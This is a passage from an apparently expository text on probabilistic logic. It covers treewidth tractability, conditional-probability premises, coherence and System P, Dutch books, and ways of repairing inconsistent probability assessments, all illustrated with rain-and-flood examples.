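In *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2011), Finger and De Bona found a phase transition in PSAT too, with both of the methods they tested. Both methods first separate the logic from the numbers. For example, the premise that A→B has probability 0.8 becomes the premise that a new atomic sentence S has probability 0.8, plus the certain premise that S is true exactly when A→B is. One method then translates the whole problem into ordinary satisfiability, and the other uses column generation with a logic-based search for the next world. Column generation performed much better than the translation.

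*Probabilistic satisfiability* (Finger and De Bona, 2015) covers algorithms with and without a phase transition, so whether hard cases cluster seems to depend on the algorithm as well as the problems.

### Premises connected like a tree

Large problems can be easy if their premises connect the atomic sentences in a simple way. Suppose there are fifty atomic sentences, A1 to A50, where A1 has probability 0.9 and each conditional from one sentence to the next, such as A1→A2, has probability 0.99. There are about 10^15 worlds, but each premise involves at most two neighbouring sentences.

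We can therefore use a separate table for each of the 49 neighbouring pairs. Each table has four unknowns, one for each combination of true and false, for 196 in total. The probabilities in each table have to add up to 1 and satisfy the premises about that pair. Two tables that share a sentence must also give it the same probability.

Replacing the worlds with these tables doesn't change the interval, because we can always join matching tables into a probability distribution over worlds. We choose a truth value for A1 using its probability in the first table, then one for A2 using its probability given A1 in the same table, then one for A3 using its probability given A2 in the second table, and so on. The resulting distribution agrees with every table, so the small program gives the exact interval for A50, which is 0.41 to 0.99.

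In *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025) extend this approach to any premises that compare weighted sums of probabilities. They link two atomic sentences whenever they occur inside the same probability, as A and B do in P(A→B). They arrange the atomic sentences in overlapping groups that form a tree. Any two linked sentences must be together in at least one group, and the groups containing a given sentence must be connected in the tree. Each group has its own table, and neighbouring tables must agree on the sentences they share.

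A group of ten sentences needs a table of 1,024 unknowns, so the difficulty of the calculation depends mostly on the size of the largest group. The "treewidth" of the premises is 1 less than the size of the largest group in the best arrangement. A chain has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2. For a fixed treewidth, the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the premises. To find the interval for a target, we include its atomic sentences when we draw the links, then minimise and maximise its probability in the small program.

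Georgakopoulos and colleagues had already found two easy cases for "X or Y" sentences in 1988. In one, the links form a tree. In the other, we can draw the network with no links crossing and every point on the outer edge. Both kinds of network have treewidth at most 2, so the 2025 result covers them.

Ganian and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-complete even when no atomic sentence is linked to more than eight others. A network with few links at each point can still have many interlocking loops, which can force the groups to be large.

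Premises that join probability statements with "or" can also make an otherwise easy problem hard. With premises such as "A has probability 1, or B has probability 1, or C has probability 0", the problem is NP-complete even when every probability concerns a single atomic sentence, because such premises can directly encode ordinary satisfiability.

Another limit applies to quantities with many possible values, such as the day of the month, because each table has an unknown for every combination of values. Ganian and colleagues prove that low treewidth alone then doesn't guarantee a method whose running time is some function of the treewidth multiplied by a fixed power of the input's length. Their proof assumes that two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are different, which nobody has proved. The NP-hardness results in this section don't depend on that assumption.

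### Wider bounds that are quick to compute

When the exact interval takes too long to find, we can settle for a wider one that is certain to contain it. For the union problem, one way to do this is to group worlds by how many events happen in them. With 18 events, this reduces the number of unknowns from 262,144 to 19, one for each possible count from 0 to 18.

The grouped program can give looser bounds because it uses only the sum of the single events' probabilities and the sum of the pairs' probabilities. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 0.5, A and B occur together with probability 0.5, and each of them occurs together with C with probability 0.05. The sums are 1.5 and 0.6, and the grouped program puts the probability of at least one event between 0.9 and 1. The individual probabilities determine it exactly. A and B must always occur together, since the pair has the same probability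 as each event alone, so the probability of at least one event is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.95.

Finer groups keep more of the information. In one program, each unknown is the probability that a particular event happens and exactly k events happen in total. Boros and Lee tighten this program with inequalities that earlier researchers had often overlooked. For example, if event A is one of exactly k events that happen, k − 1 others happen too, so among the worlds with exactly k events, the other events' probabilities must add up to at least (k − 1) times A's probability.

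Boros and Lee generated test problems and compared the bounds with the exact ends of the range. For 18 events, the upper bound was too high by 16.6% of the exact value on average, and the new inequalities reduced this to 13.7%. The lower bound's average error fell from 2.1% to 1.8%.

A program that tracks pairs of events in the same way was much more accurate. For 15 events, its average error was 2.5% for the upper bound and 1.6% for the lower bound. Extra inequalities reduced these errors to 1.8% and 1.5%. The upper bound's error grows with the number of events. Without the extra inequalities, it was 0.15% for eight events.

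Boros and Lee also prove that the pair program would give the exact ends if we added every valid inequality of this kind. There are exponentially many of them, so in practice we can use only some.

### Sentences with "every" and "some"

All these methods require us to tell which combinations of truth values are consistent. This may be slow for propositional sentences but is always possible, whereas it may be impossible for sentences with quantifiers, such as "every street that gets rain floods". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is consistent. We may therefore be unable to list the worlds, which is the first step of the calculation.

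We can still get a correct interval by keeping every combination that we haven't shown to be contradictory. Extra combinations can only add distributions, so the interval may be too wide but never too narrow. In the rain example, if we failed to notice that A and A→B can't both be true while B is false, the interval for B would run from 0 to 0.8 instead of 0.5 to 0.8.

A finite list of sentences has only finitely many combinations to test, and a systematic search for proofs eventually finds every contradictory one. The interval therefore narrows to the entailed one after a finite time. But no general method can tell us when this has happened, because a combination that we haven't refuted may be consistent, or it may be contradictory and need a longer proof to refute.

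## What changes when a premise is a conditional probability?

Every premise so far has given the probability of a sentence, and "if it rains tonight, the street floods" has been the material conditional A→B. But someone who gives this a probability of 0.8 may mean that a flood has probability 0.8 supposing that it rains. This is the conditional probability P(B|A), which equals P(A and B)/P(A). No sentence built from A and B has this probability in every model, so it needs a new kind of premise. (A later section reports experiments on how people read "if".)

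### Two readings of "if"

With P(A) = 0.7, the two readings split the rainy part of the probability differently:

| Tonight | If A→B has probability 0.8 | If B given A has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and a flood | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Rain and no flood | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| No rain | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On the conditional reading, rain without a flood has probability 0.14, a fifth of 0.7, which leaves 0.56 for rain with a flood. Floods on dry nights can again add anything from 0 to 0.3, so P(B) must lie between 0.56 and 0.86 instead of between 0.5 and 0.8.

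In general, if P(A) = a and P(B|A) = b, rain and a flood occur together with probability ab, and dry nights add at most 1 − a. This gives:

ab ≤ P(B) ≤ ab + 1 − a = 1 − a(1 − b)

Hansen and colleagues derive the same bounds using Boole's method of eliminating unknowns, and extend them to premises whose probabilities are given as intervals. If P(A) is between 0.6 and 0.7 and P(B|A) is between 0.8 and 0.9, then P(B) is at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and at most 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94.

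In any model, the material conditional A→B is at least as probable as B given A. The difference is P(not A) × P(not B|A), which is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in the last column of the table. It can be much larger. For example, if A is "it rains", with probability 0.01, and B is "the street floods", which never happens when it rains, then A→B has probability 0.99 and P(B|A) is 0.

The gap affects what we can infer from the probability of B. If B has probability x, A→B has a probability between x and 1, because A→B is true whenever B is. *Probability Logic* (2019) points out that P(B|A), by contrast, can then be anything from 0 to 1. If we are 90% sure that the street will stay dry, the material conditional "if the water main bursts, the street will stay dry" must be at least 90% probable. Offering that conditional as advice would mislead the people who live there, since a burst main would probably wet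 the street.

In *The Logic of Conditionals*, Adams (1965) argued that applying ordinary propositional logic to everyday conditionals leads to fallacies like this one. According to van Rooij and Mirabile (2021), the assertability of "if A, then B" depends on P(B|A) in Adams's account, and several familiar patterns of inference fail.

### Chaining and contraposition fail

One of these patterns is chaining, the inference from "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" to "if A, then C". Suppose we have records of 1,000 nights. The water main burst (A) on 10 of them, and the street flooded (B) on 9 of those 10. It also flooded on 91 other nights, and it rained (C) on all 91. It rained on none of the nights when the main burst. Then:

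- P(B|A) = 9/10 = 0.9
- P(C|B) = 91/100 = 0.91
- P(C|A) = 0

If a water main bursts, the street probably floods, and if the street floods, it has probably rained. But if the main bursts, it hasn't rained.

We can also make P(C|A) equal to 1 without changing the other two probabilities, by letting it rain on all 10 nights with a burst main and removing the rain from 9 of the other 91 floods. Mixing the two sets of records gives every value in between, so P(C|A) can be anything from 0 to 1 given these premises. Raising the premises' probabilities doesn't narrow this range as long as they stay below 1, because we can make burst mains rarer.

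The material conditionals do chain. In the original records, A→B is false on 1 night, B→C on 9 and A→C on 10, so A→C has probability 0.99, which is high only because the main rarely bursts. According to Adams, propositional logic becomes unsafe when learning that the conclusion's condition is true would make us withdraw a premise. Here, learning that the main has burst would make us withdraw "if the street floods, it has rained".

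One way to repair the inference is to add a premise about how common A is. Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015), in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, add t, the probability of A given that A or B is true. If x is P(C|B), y is P(B|A) and t is above 0, then P(C|A) is at least

xy − (1 − t)(1 − x)/t

whenever this is positive. In the records, t is 10/101 and the bound is exactly 0. If t were 0.5, with the same x and y, P(C|A) would have to be at least 0.819 − 0.09 = 0.729.

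Contraposition, the inference from "if A, then B" to "if not B, then not A", fails too. Suppose that students who study hard pass an exam with probability 0.9. If everyone studies hard, then everyone who fails has studied hard, so the probability that a student who fails did not study hard is 0. *Probabilistic Weak Contraposition* (Castronovo, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo, 2026) shows that adding a premise about P(not B) can make the inference informative. If P(B|A) = x and P(not B) = y, then P(not A|not B) can be anything from (x + y − 1)/(xy) to 1, or from 0 to 1 if x + y is at most 1.

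We can check this with 1,000 students, of whom 200 fail. At most 800 students both studied and passed. Since 9 out of 10 who studied passed, at most 800/9, or about 89, studied and failed. So at least 111 of the 200 who failed hadn't studied, a share of 0.56, as in the formula. If only 50 fail, then by the same calculation, all of them could have studied.

### Conditional premises are linear

Although a conditional probability is a ratio, a premise that states its value is linear. In the rain example, P(B|A) = 0.8 means that P(A and B) = 0.8 × P(A), which we can write as

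0.2p1 − 0.8p2 = 0

where p1 is the probability of rain with a flood and p2 the probability of rain without one. If the premise gives an interval from l to u instead, it becomes two inequalities: P(A and B) is at least l × P(A) and at most u × P(A).

The premise is linear because 0.8 is a fixed number, whereas independence multiplies two unknowns. A conditional premise therefore doesn't create the gaps that independence can, and we can add it to the linear program like any other premise.

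Adding 0.8 times the sum of all the world probabilities to both sides gives an equivalent equation:

p1 + 0.8p3 + 0.8p4 = 0.8

The coefficients are now 1 for rain with a flood, 0 for rain without a flood, and 0.8 for the two dry worlds. Hansen and colleagues observe that these are the values de Finetti gave to a conditional bet. A ticket on "a flood, if it rains" costs $0.80, which is refunded if it doesn't rain. If it rains, the ticket pays $1 if there is a flood and nothing otherwise.

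### Conditional targets and the Charnes–Cooper method

A conditional target is harder to bound, because we have to minimise or maximise a ratio of two unknown sums. Suppose we keep P(A) = 0.7 and P(B|A) = 0.8, and want the probability that it rained given that the street flooded, which is P(A|B) = p1/(p1 + p3).

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper found a change of variables that makes such a problem linear. We divide every world's probability by the probability of the condition, here P(B). The new unknowns are q1 = p1/P(B), and so on for the other worlds, plus t = 1/P(B). The equations become:

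- q1 + q3 = 1 (the flooded worlds)
- q1 + q2 + q3 + q4 = t (all the worlds)
- q1 + q2 = 0.7t (rain)
- q1 = 0.8(q1 + q2) (a flood given rain)

The target is now q1. Solving the equations in terms of t gives q1 = 0.56t, q2 = 0.14t, q3 = 1 − 0.56t and q4 = 0.86t − 1. None of these can be negative, so t is between 1/0.86 and 1/0.56, and q1 is between 0.65 and 1. The street floods on every dry night at the lower end and on no dry night at the upper end.

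The method also shows that the range for a conditional target is a closed interval if there are finitely many premises, each giving a value or a closed interval, and some model gives the condition positive probability. Each such model corresponds to exactly one solution of the new equations, and we can recover it by dividing the q's by t, which is always at least 1. A mixture of two solutions is also a solution, so the range has no gaps. If the condition's probability can be arbitrarily close to 0, t has no upper limit, so the set of solutions is unbounded. The range still includes its endpoints, because a linear program attains its minimum and maximum when the quantity it optimises is bounded, and the target always lies between 0 and 1.

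Frisch and Haddawy's proof that the range is closed contains a slip. They take the range to be empty if even one model gives the condition probability 0, but it is empty only if every model does. With no premises, for example, some models give A probability 0, yet the range for P(B|A) runs from 0 to 1.

### Colds, flu and fever

Frisch and Haddawy work through a medical example with their inference rules. The premises are:

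- P(flu) = 0.01
- P(cold) = 0.05
- P(fever) is between 0.05 and 0.1
- P(fever|flu) is between 0.8 and 0.9
- P(fever|cold) is between 0.3 and 0.4

A patient has a fever. How probable is it that the patient has a cold or the flu?

1. Multiplying P(flu) by P(fever|flu) puts the probability of flu and fever together between 0.008 and 0.009.
2. Dividing by P(fever) puts P(flu|fever) between 0.008/0.1 = 0.08 and 0.009/0.05 = 0.18.
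3. In the same way, cold and fever occur together with a probability between 0.015 and 0.02, so P(cold|fever) is between 0.15 and 0.4.
4. The "or" rule then puts P(cold or flu|fever) between 0.15 and 0.18 + 0.4 = 0.58.

A chain of rules can give an interval that is too wide, but this one gives the entailed interval. We can confirm this by finding a population of 10,000 people that attains each endpoint. In both populations, 500 people have a cold and 100 have the flu.

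| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| People with a fever | 1,000 | 500 |
| Fever and a cold | 150 | 200 |
| Fever and the flu | 80, all of whom also have a cold | 90, none of whom has a cold |
| Fever and at least one of the two | 150 | 290 |
| Share of fevers | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The interval is wide mainly because the premises don't specify how common fever is or how often the two illnesses occur together. Even if we knew that exactly 7% of people had a fever, the interval would still run from 0.015/0.07 = 0.21 to 0.029/0.07 = 0.41.

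### Conditions with probability 0

The ratio P(A and B)/P(A) is undefined when P(A) is 0, so we have to decide whether a model with P(A) = 0 satisfies a premise about P(B|A). Frisch and Haddawy count the premise as true. The linear constraint P(A and B) = 0.8 × P(A) has the same effect, because it reduces to 0 = 0. This convention keeps the calculation simple, but a model with P(A) = 0 then satisfies even conflicting premises about P(B|A).

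Hansen and colleagues discuss an example from Giulianella Coletti and Romano Scozzafava. Let A be that it rains tonight and B that there is a flood. Suppose one forecaster puts P(B|A) at 1/3, and another puts P(not B|A) at 1/3. These can't both be right, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The premises still have models, however, if they are read as the constraints P(A and B) = 1/3 × P(A) and P(A and not B) = 1/3 × P(A). Adding these gives P(A) = 2/3 × P(A), so the premises entail that the probability of rain is 0.

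The range of possible answers to any further question about rainy nights is then empty, because no model gives rain positive probability. A program that only checks whether the premises have a model would report no conflict.

### Conditional probability as a basic notion

De Finetti's conditional bets can avoid this. In *Probabilistic Logic under Coherence, Model-Theoretic Probabilistic Logic, and Default Reasoning*, Biazzo, Gilio and colleagues (2001) explain that P(B|A) is the price someone would accept for a ticket on B that becomes void if A is false. This price is defined without P(A), so it makes sense even if the person gives A probability 0. Conditional probability is then basic, and the ratio formula follows when P(A) is above 0.

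Coletti, Scozzafava and Angelo Gilio developed this idea into a theory of coherent conditional probabilities. Prices are coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. With conditional bets, we have to ignore the worlds where every bet in the combination is void. Nobody wins or loses anything in those worlds, so if we included them, prices could count as coherent even when a combination loses in every other world.

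Biazzo and colleagues prove that premises are coherent exactly when every nonempty subset of them has a model that gives positive probability to the condition of at least one premise in the subset. The two forecasters' premises fail this test because their only condition is rain, and every model of both premises gives rain probability 0.

We don't have to check every selection separately. We can test coherence in rounds:

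1. Find a model of the premises in which it is certain that at least one of their conditions holds. If there is none, the premises are incoherent.
2. Set aside every premise whose condition has positive probability in this model.
3. Repeat with the remaining premises and a new model, until no premises are left.

The result is a sequence of distributions instead of one. We calculate a conditional probability from the first distribution in the sequence that gives its condition positive probability. Later distributions therefore describe what we would believe if something happened that had probability zero under the earlier ones.

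For example, suppose a homeowner is certain that a street will stay dry. If the probability that a dam upstream breaks is above 0, then by the ratio formula the homeowner must also be certain that the street will stay dry if the dam breaks. Under coherence, the homeowner can give a break probability 0 and still think that it would flood the street. *Probability Logic* gives the general result: if P(B) is 1, P(B|A) can still be anything from 0 to 1.

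Testing coherence requires solving up to one linear program for each conditional premise, while testing whether the premises have a model requires only one in total. The extra computation is manageable because each program is of the same kind as the one used to test for a model. Biazzo (2005), in *Probabilistic Logic under Coherence*, notes that methods such as column generation apply directly.

### Birds and penguins

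Biazzo and colleagues compare the two approaches using four pieces of information:

- All penguins are birds.
- P(has legs|bird) = 1
- P(flies|bird) = 1
- P(flies|penguin) is between 0 and 0.05

Under the standard definition of entailment, penguins must have probability 0. If they had positive probability, at least 95% of them would be birds that don't fly, but birds that don't fly have probability 0. Since penguins have positive probability in no model, the range for P(flies|penguin) is empty, even though one of the premises gives the answer directly.

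The coherence approach gives the expected interval for P(flies|penguin), 0 to 0.05. In the first round, we can put all the probability on birds that fly, have legs and aren't penguins. This satisfies both premises about birds, so we set them aside. Only the premise about penguins remains, and a new distribution over penguins can satisfy it with any share of fliers in that interval.

But by the second round we have set aside the premise that birds have legs, so nothing stops the new distribution from describing penguins without legs. The table also includes the results when we drop the premise about flying penguins:

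| Premises | Target | Standard entailment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penguin premise | A penguin flies | exactly 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Without the penguin premise | A penguin has legs | exactly 1 | 0 to 1 |
| With the penguin premise | A penguin flies | empty | 0 to 0.05 |
| With the penguin premise | A penguin has legs | empty | 0 to 1 |

In *Nonmonotonic Probabilistic Logics between Model-Theoretic Probabilistic Logic and Probabilistic Logic under Coherence*, Lukasiewicz considers standard entailment too strong here and coherence too weak. The desirable conclusions from all four premises are that penguins rarely fly and that they have legs. Lukasiewicz therefore defines intermediate kinds of entailment, in which premises are ranked and the more general ones are dropped first when they conflict.

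But standard entailment has its advantage in the first two rows only when the probabilities are exactly 1. Biazzo and colleagues consider a premise that puts P(has wings|bird) between 0.95 and 1. Penguins could all be among the exceptions, so P(has wings|penguin) can be anywhere from 0 to 1 under both approaches. The conflict about flying also disappears if P(flies|bird) is between 0.9 and 0.95, because penguins can then be a small minority of birds. Standard entailment then puts P(flies|penguin) between 0 and 0.05 too.

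Under coherence, penguins can have probability 0, so the conclusion about legs does not follow. If we drop the premise about flying and add that penguins have a probability of at least 0.001, the conclusion follows under coherence too. More generally, the two approaches agree when the premises are coherent and imply that the target's condition has positive probability, but they disagree about conditions that can have probability 0 under the premises.

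The result also depends on how we use the information that a particular bird, Tweety, is a penguin. Lukasiewicz compares two ways in *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints*, with P(flies|bird) between 0.9 and 0.95. If we condition the target on "Tweety is a penguin", the probability that Tweety flies is between 0 and 0.05. If we instead add the premise that Tweety is a penguin with probability 1, no probability distribution satisfies all the premises, because Tweety would certainly be both a bird that probably flies and a penguin that probably doesn't.

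Conclusions can change with new information even though entailment is monotonic, because the new information changes which conditional probability we are evaluating. For example, when the target's condition changes from "bird" to "penguin", the answer can move from above 0.9 to below 0.05.

### Adams's entailment between conditionals

Adams wanted to know which inferences are safe when the premises are conditionals with high probabilities. A set of conditionals entails "if A, then B" in his sense if we can guarantee that P(B|A) is as close to 1 as we like by making the premises' conditional probabilities close enough to 1. The guarantee has to hold in every model that gives all the conditions positive probability. Chaining, which infers "if A, then C" from "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", fails this test because P(C|A) can be 0 however close P(B|A) and P(C|B) are to 1.

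*On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) explains why Adams couldn't use a simpler definition of entailment, requiring only that the conclusion has probability 1 whenever all the premises do. Contraposition would always meet that requirement. If P(B|A) is 1 and both A and "not B" have positive probability, then P(not A|not B) is also 1. The same holds when A or "not B" has probability 0, because Adams set a conditional probability to 1 when its condition had probability 0.

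Under coherence, the simpler definition works. Contraposition fails, as Adams wanted, because P(B|A) can be 1 while P(not A|not B) is 0 if "not B" has probability 0. *Probabilistic entailment in the setting of coherence* (2013) shows in general that consistent conditional premises entail a conditional conclusion in Adams's sense exactly when every coherent assignment that gives all the premises probability 1 also gives the conclusion probability 1.

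This relation also matches System P, a set of rules from artificial intelligence for reasoning with defaults such as "birds normally fly". Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor proposed it in 1990. Biazzo and colleagues prove that System P is the special case of coherent entailment in which every conditional probability is 1. System P therefore doesn't let us conclude that penguins have legs either.

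### Exact bounds for the rules of System P

In practice, "normally" rarely means a probability of exactly 1, so we need to know how much certainty each rule loses. Gilio, in *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P*, calculates the exact intervals. The table gives the main ones, with x and y for the two premises' probabilities and A, B and C logically unrelated:

| Rule | Premise with probability x | Premise with probability y | Conclusion | Lower end | Upper end |
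|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | B given A | C given A | B and C, given A | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(x, y) |
| Cautious monotonicity | C given A | B given A | C given A and B | max(0, (x + y − 1)/y) | min(1, x/y) |
| Cut | C given A and B | B given A | C given A | xy | xy + 1 − y |
| Or | C given A | C given B | C given A or B | xy/(x + y − xy) | (x + y − 2xy)/(1 − xy) |

When a formula would divide by 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1.

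Cut is the safe version of chaining because its first premise concerns the probability of C given both A and B, rather than B alone. In the burst-main example, P(rain|flood) is 0.91, but P(rain|burst main and flood) is 0, so Cut doesn't let us conclude that rain is likely given a burst main.

In Gilio's example, if Linda goes to a party, Steve goes with probability 0.8, and if both go, the party is quiet with probability 0.9. How probable is it that the party is quiet if Linda goes?

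Parties with both guests contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If Linda goes, Steve stays away with probability 0.2. The premises don't determine how likely parties without him are to be quiet, so these contribute anything from 0 to 0.2. The conclusion's probability is therefore between 0.72 and 0.92. This is the same calculation as in the rain example, with everything conditional on Linda's going. If we know only that the premises' probabilities are at least 0.8 and 0.9, the lower end is still 0.72 but the upper end is 1.

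Under the Or rule, the conclusion can be less probable than either premise. If P(C|A) and P(C|B) are both 0.9, P(C|A or B) can be as low as 0.81/0.99, or about 0.82. This happens when A and B share all their cases where C is true but none of their cases where C is false. Combining A and B then doubles the number of cases where C is false without adding any where it is true.

These bounds are exact for each rule, but a chain of rules can lose information. Gilio adds the premise that if Steve goes, Linda goes with a probability of at least 0.95. By the Cut rule, if Steve goes, the party is quiet with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The Or rule combines this with the lower bound of 0.72 for a quiet party if Linda goes. The result is that if at least one of them goes, the party is quiet with a probability of at least 0.64.

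The three premises guarantee a probability of at least 0.69. For every 100 parties with both guests, there are at most 25 with Linda but not Steve and about 5.3 with Steve but not Linda. At least 90 of these roughly 130.3 parties are quiet. The Or rule gives a weaker bound because it uses only the two conclusions from Cut, and so loses the information that Linda and Steve usually go together.

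## What follows when no model fits the premises?

Some sets of premises have no model. Suppose one forecaster gives rain (A) a probability of 0.3, and another gives the material conditional "if it rains, the street floods" (A→B) a probability of 0.5. Rain without a flood must then have a probability of 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 given to rain itself. If we solve the equations anyway, rain with a flood gets a probability of −0.2.

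We can also see the conflict without solving the equations. A is true on every rainy night and A→B is true on every dry night, so at least one of the two sentences is true in every world. Their probabilities must therefore add up to at least 1, but here they add up to 0.8.

### Conditions of possible experience

This requirement is one of the "conditions of possible experience" that Boole found by eliminating unknowns. Premises have a model exactly when they meet every condition on the full list for their sentences. For A and A→B, the full list is:

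- P(A) ≤ 1
- P(A→B) ≤ 1
- P(A) + P(A→B) ≥ 1

*What makes quantum clicks special?* (2017) describes a general method for finding the list, based on work by the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky and others. It uses the convex hull of the worlds, as in Nilsson's tetrahedron, and each face of the hull gives one condition. Here the worlds give three different points, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which form a triangle whose sides give the three conditions. The forecasters' point, (0.3, 0.5), lies outside the triangle, beyond the side that joins (1, 0) to (0, 1).

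Some conflicts are easy to spot. In an example from van der Gaag, an expert gives one sentence a probability of 0.28 and its conjunction with another sentence a probability of 0.34. Other conflicts appear only when we combine several premises. Hansen and colleagues list the conditions for Boole's challenge problem, in which rain and a burst main are the only causes of a flood. One of them is:

P(rain) + P(burst main and flood) ≤ 1 + P(rain and flood)

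Suppose these three probabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Any two of the premises have a model, but all three together do not, because the first two probabilities add up to 1.2, which is more than 1 plus the third. Rain without a flood would take up 0.8 of the probability, leaving only 0.2 for floods with a burst main, which need 0.3.

In *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*, Abramsky (2020) derives many conditions from one fact. If m sentences can't all be true together, then in every world at least one of them is false, so their probabilities add up to at most m − 1. For example, "not A" and "not (A→B)" can't both be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. The forecasters' numbers give 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so no model fits them.

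The full list of conditions can be very long. *New optimal tests of quantum nonlocality* reports 684 for a problem with only 15 probabilities. But we don't need the list to test a particular set of premises, since the linear program shows whether they have a model.

### A sure loss

A violated condition also gives us a way to win money. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets that pay $1 if a sentence is true, and charges $0.30 for A and $0.50 for A→B. A customer who buys one of each pays $0.80 and collects at least $1:

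| Tonight | Bookmaker takes in | Bookmaker pays out | Bookmaker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and a flood | $0.80 | $2 | −$1.20 |
| Rain and no flood | $0.80 | $1 | −$0.20 |
| No rain | $0.80 | $1 | −$0.20 |

De Finetti proved in 1931 that such a set of bets exists exactly when no model fits the prices. The theorem assumes that the bookmaker will both sell and buy tickets at the stated prices. The customer needs the bookmaker to buy when prices are too high. For example, if tickets on heads and on tails cost $0.60 each, the customer profits by selling the bookmaker one of each.

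One half of the proof starts from a model that fits the prices. Each ticket's price equals its average payout in that model, so the bookmaker's average result is 0 for any combination of tickets. The bookmaker therefore can't lose money in every world, because the average would then be negative.

For the other half, we have to find the bets when there is no model. The point for the stated prices then lies outside the convex hull of the worlds, so we can place a flat boundary between the point and the hull. The customer buys each ticket in the quantity given by its coefficient in the boundary's equation, or sells if the coefficient is negative. In the example, the boundary can be any line P(A) + P(A→B) = k with k between 0.8 and 1, and both coefficients are 1. Mundici proves this half with Gordan's theorem, a relative of the duality theorem for linear programs. By Gordan's theorem, if no stakes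 produce a sure loss, there are nonnegative weights for the worlds that make every bet balance. These weights, scaled to add up to 1, are a model.

Philosophers use the theorem to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet is fair by the person's own degrees of belief, but the bets together guarantee a loss. The argument assumes that degrees of belief are linked to the bets a person would accept.

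The sure-loss argument also requires one person to hold all the beliefs. If one bookmaker sells the ticket on A and another sells the ticket on A→B, the customer still gains at least $0.20, but neither bookmaker faces a sure loss. Similarly, the two forecasters contradict each other, but each may be coherent.

### Why everything follows

If the premises have no model, the entailed interval is empty. The premises then entail every claim about the target, because no model of the premises makes the claim false. So the forecasters' premises entail that a flood has probability 0.9, and also that it has probability 0.1. Similarly, a contradiction in classical logic entails every sentence, a property called "explosion".

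An empty interval is a useful warning to someone who can correct the premises. Van der Gaag thinks the best solution is to reassess the numbers. But Hansen and colleagues note that conflicts are not uncommon when several experts supply probabilities for different parts of an expert system, and the experts may no longer be available when a user asks a question.

Explosion also lets a small conflict affect every conclusion. Potyka and Thimm, in *Consolidation of Probabilistic Knowledge Bases by Inconsistency Minimization*, point out that conflicts often involve only a small part of the premises, or only small differences between experts. If P(A) and P(A→B) are both 0.5, the interval for B runs from 0 to 0.5. Lowering P(A) to 0.499 makes the interval empty. If the premises also include an undisputed probability of 0.2 that a train is late, the interval for the train being late becomes empty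 too.

### Repairing the premises

Hansen and colleagues describe two ways to make premises consistent again. One is to drop as few premises as possible. Here dropping either premise is enough. Without the premise about rain, the probability of a flood can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and without the conditional it can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The other way is to widen the stated intervals by the smallest possible total amount, which we can find with a linear program. The forecasters' numbers add up to 0.2 too little, so the upper limits have to rise by 0.2 in total. The program doesn't determine how to divide the 0.2 between them, but we can settle this by weighting the premises. If we trust the rain forecast more, we give changes to it a larger weight, and the conditional's upper limit rises by the whole 0.2.

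Van der Gaag suggests allowing every estimate the same margin of error. The smallest margin that works here is 0.1, which leaves 0.4 as the only possible value for rain and 0.6 for the conditional. Van der Gaag also shows that multiplying all the probabilities by a constant sometimes restores consistency. Here, multiplying by 1.25 gives 0.375 and 0.625, which add up to 1. Van der Gaag calls the proposed repairs ad hoc.

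Nilsson suggests moving to a "nearby" point in the consistent region, perhaps adjusting some probabilities more than others. The nearest point depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the changes, every point from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.5, 0.5) on the side of the triangle is equally near. If we add up their squares, or look only at the largest change, the nearest point is (0.4, 0.6).

| Repair | P(A) | P(A→B) | Interval for B |
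|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the premise about A | none stated | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Drop the conditional | 0.3 | none stated | 0 to 1 |
| Change only P(A) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change only P(A→B) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Change both equally | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Multiply both by 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 to 0.625 |

The choice of distance matters even more when several sources disagree about one sentence. Suppose three forecasters give rain probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. Minimizing the total change gives the median, 0.3, minimizing the sum of squared changes gives the mean, 0.4, and minimizing the largest change gives 0.45, halfway between the extremes. An outlier therefore has little effect on the median, while the halfway point depends only on the lowest and highest forecasts.

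Potyka and Thimm list properties that a good repair should have. One is that no other repair should be at least as close to every stated probability and closer to some. This rules out multiplying the forecasters' numbers by 2, which gives 0.6 and 1. But the last four repairs in the table all have this property, so we can't use it to choose among them. Another property is continuity: a small change in the stated probabilities should lead to a small change in the repaired ones. Dropping premises isn't continuous, because we lose a whole premise even when the conflict is only 0.001.

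### Entailment from the closest distributions

Potyka and Thimm's *Probabilistic Reasoning with Inconsistent Beliefs Using Inconsistency Measures* extends probabilistic entailment to inconsistent premises by keeping every distribution that is as close as possible to satisfying them, rather than choosing one repaired set of numbers. The paper calls these distributions "generalized models". When the premises are consistent, these are the ordinary models, so the result is the same as in ordinary probabilistic entailment. When the premises are inconsistent, the generalized models still form a closed set that contains all mixtures of its members, so the target's possible probabilities again form a closed interval.

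The smallest distance also measures how inconsistent the premises are. For the two forecasters, it is:

- 0.2 if we add up the changes
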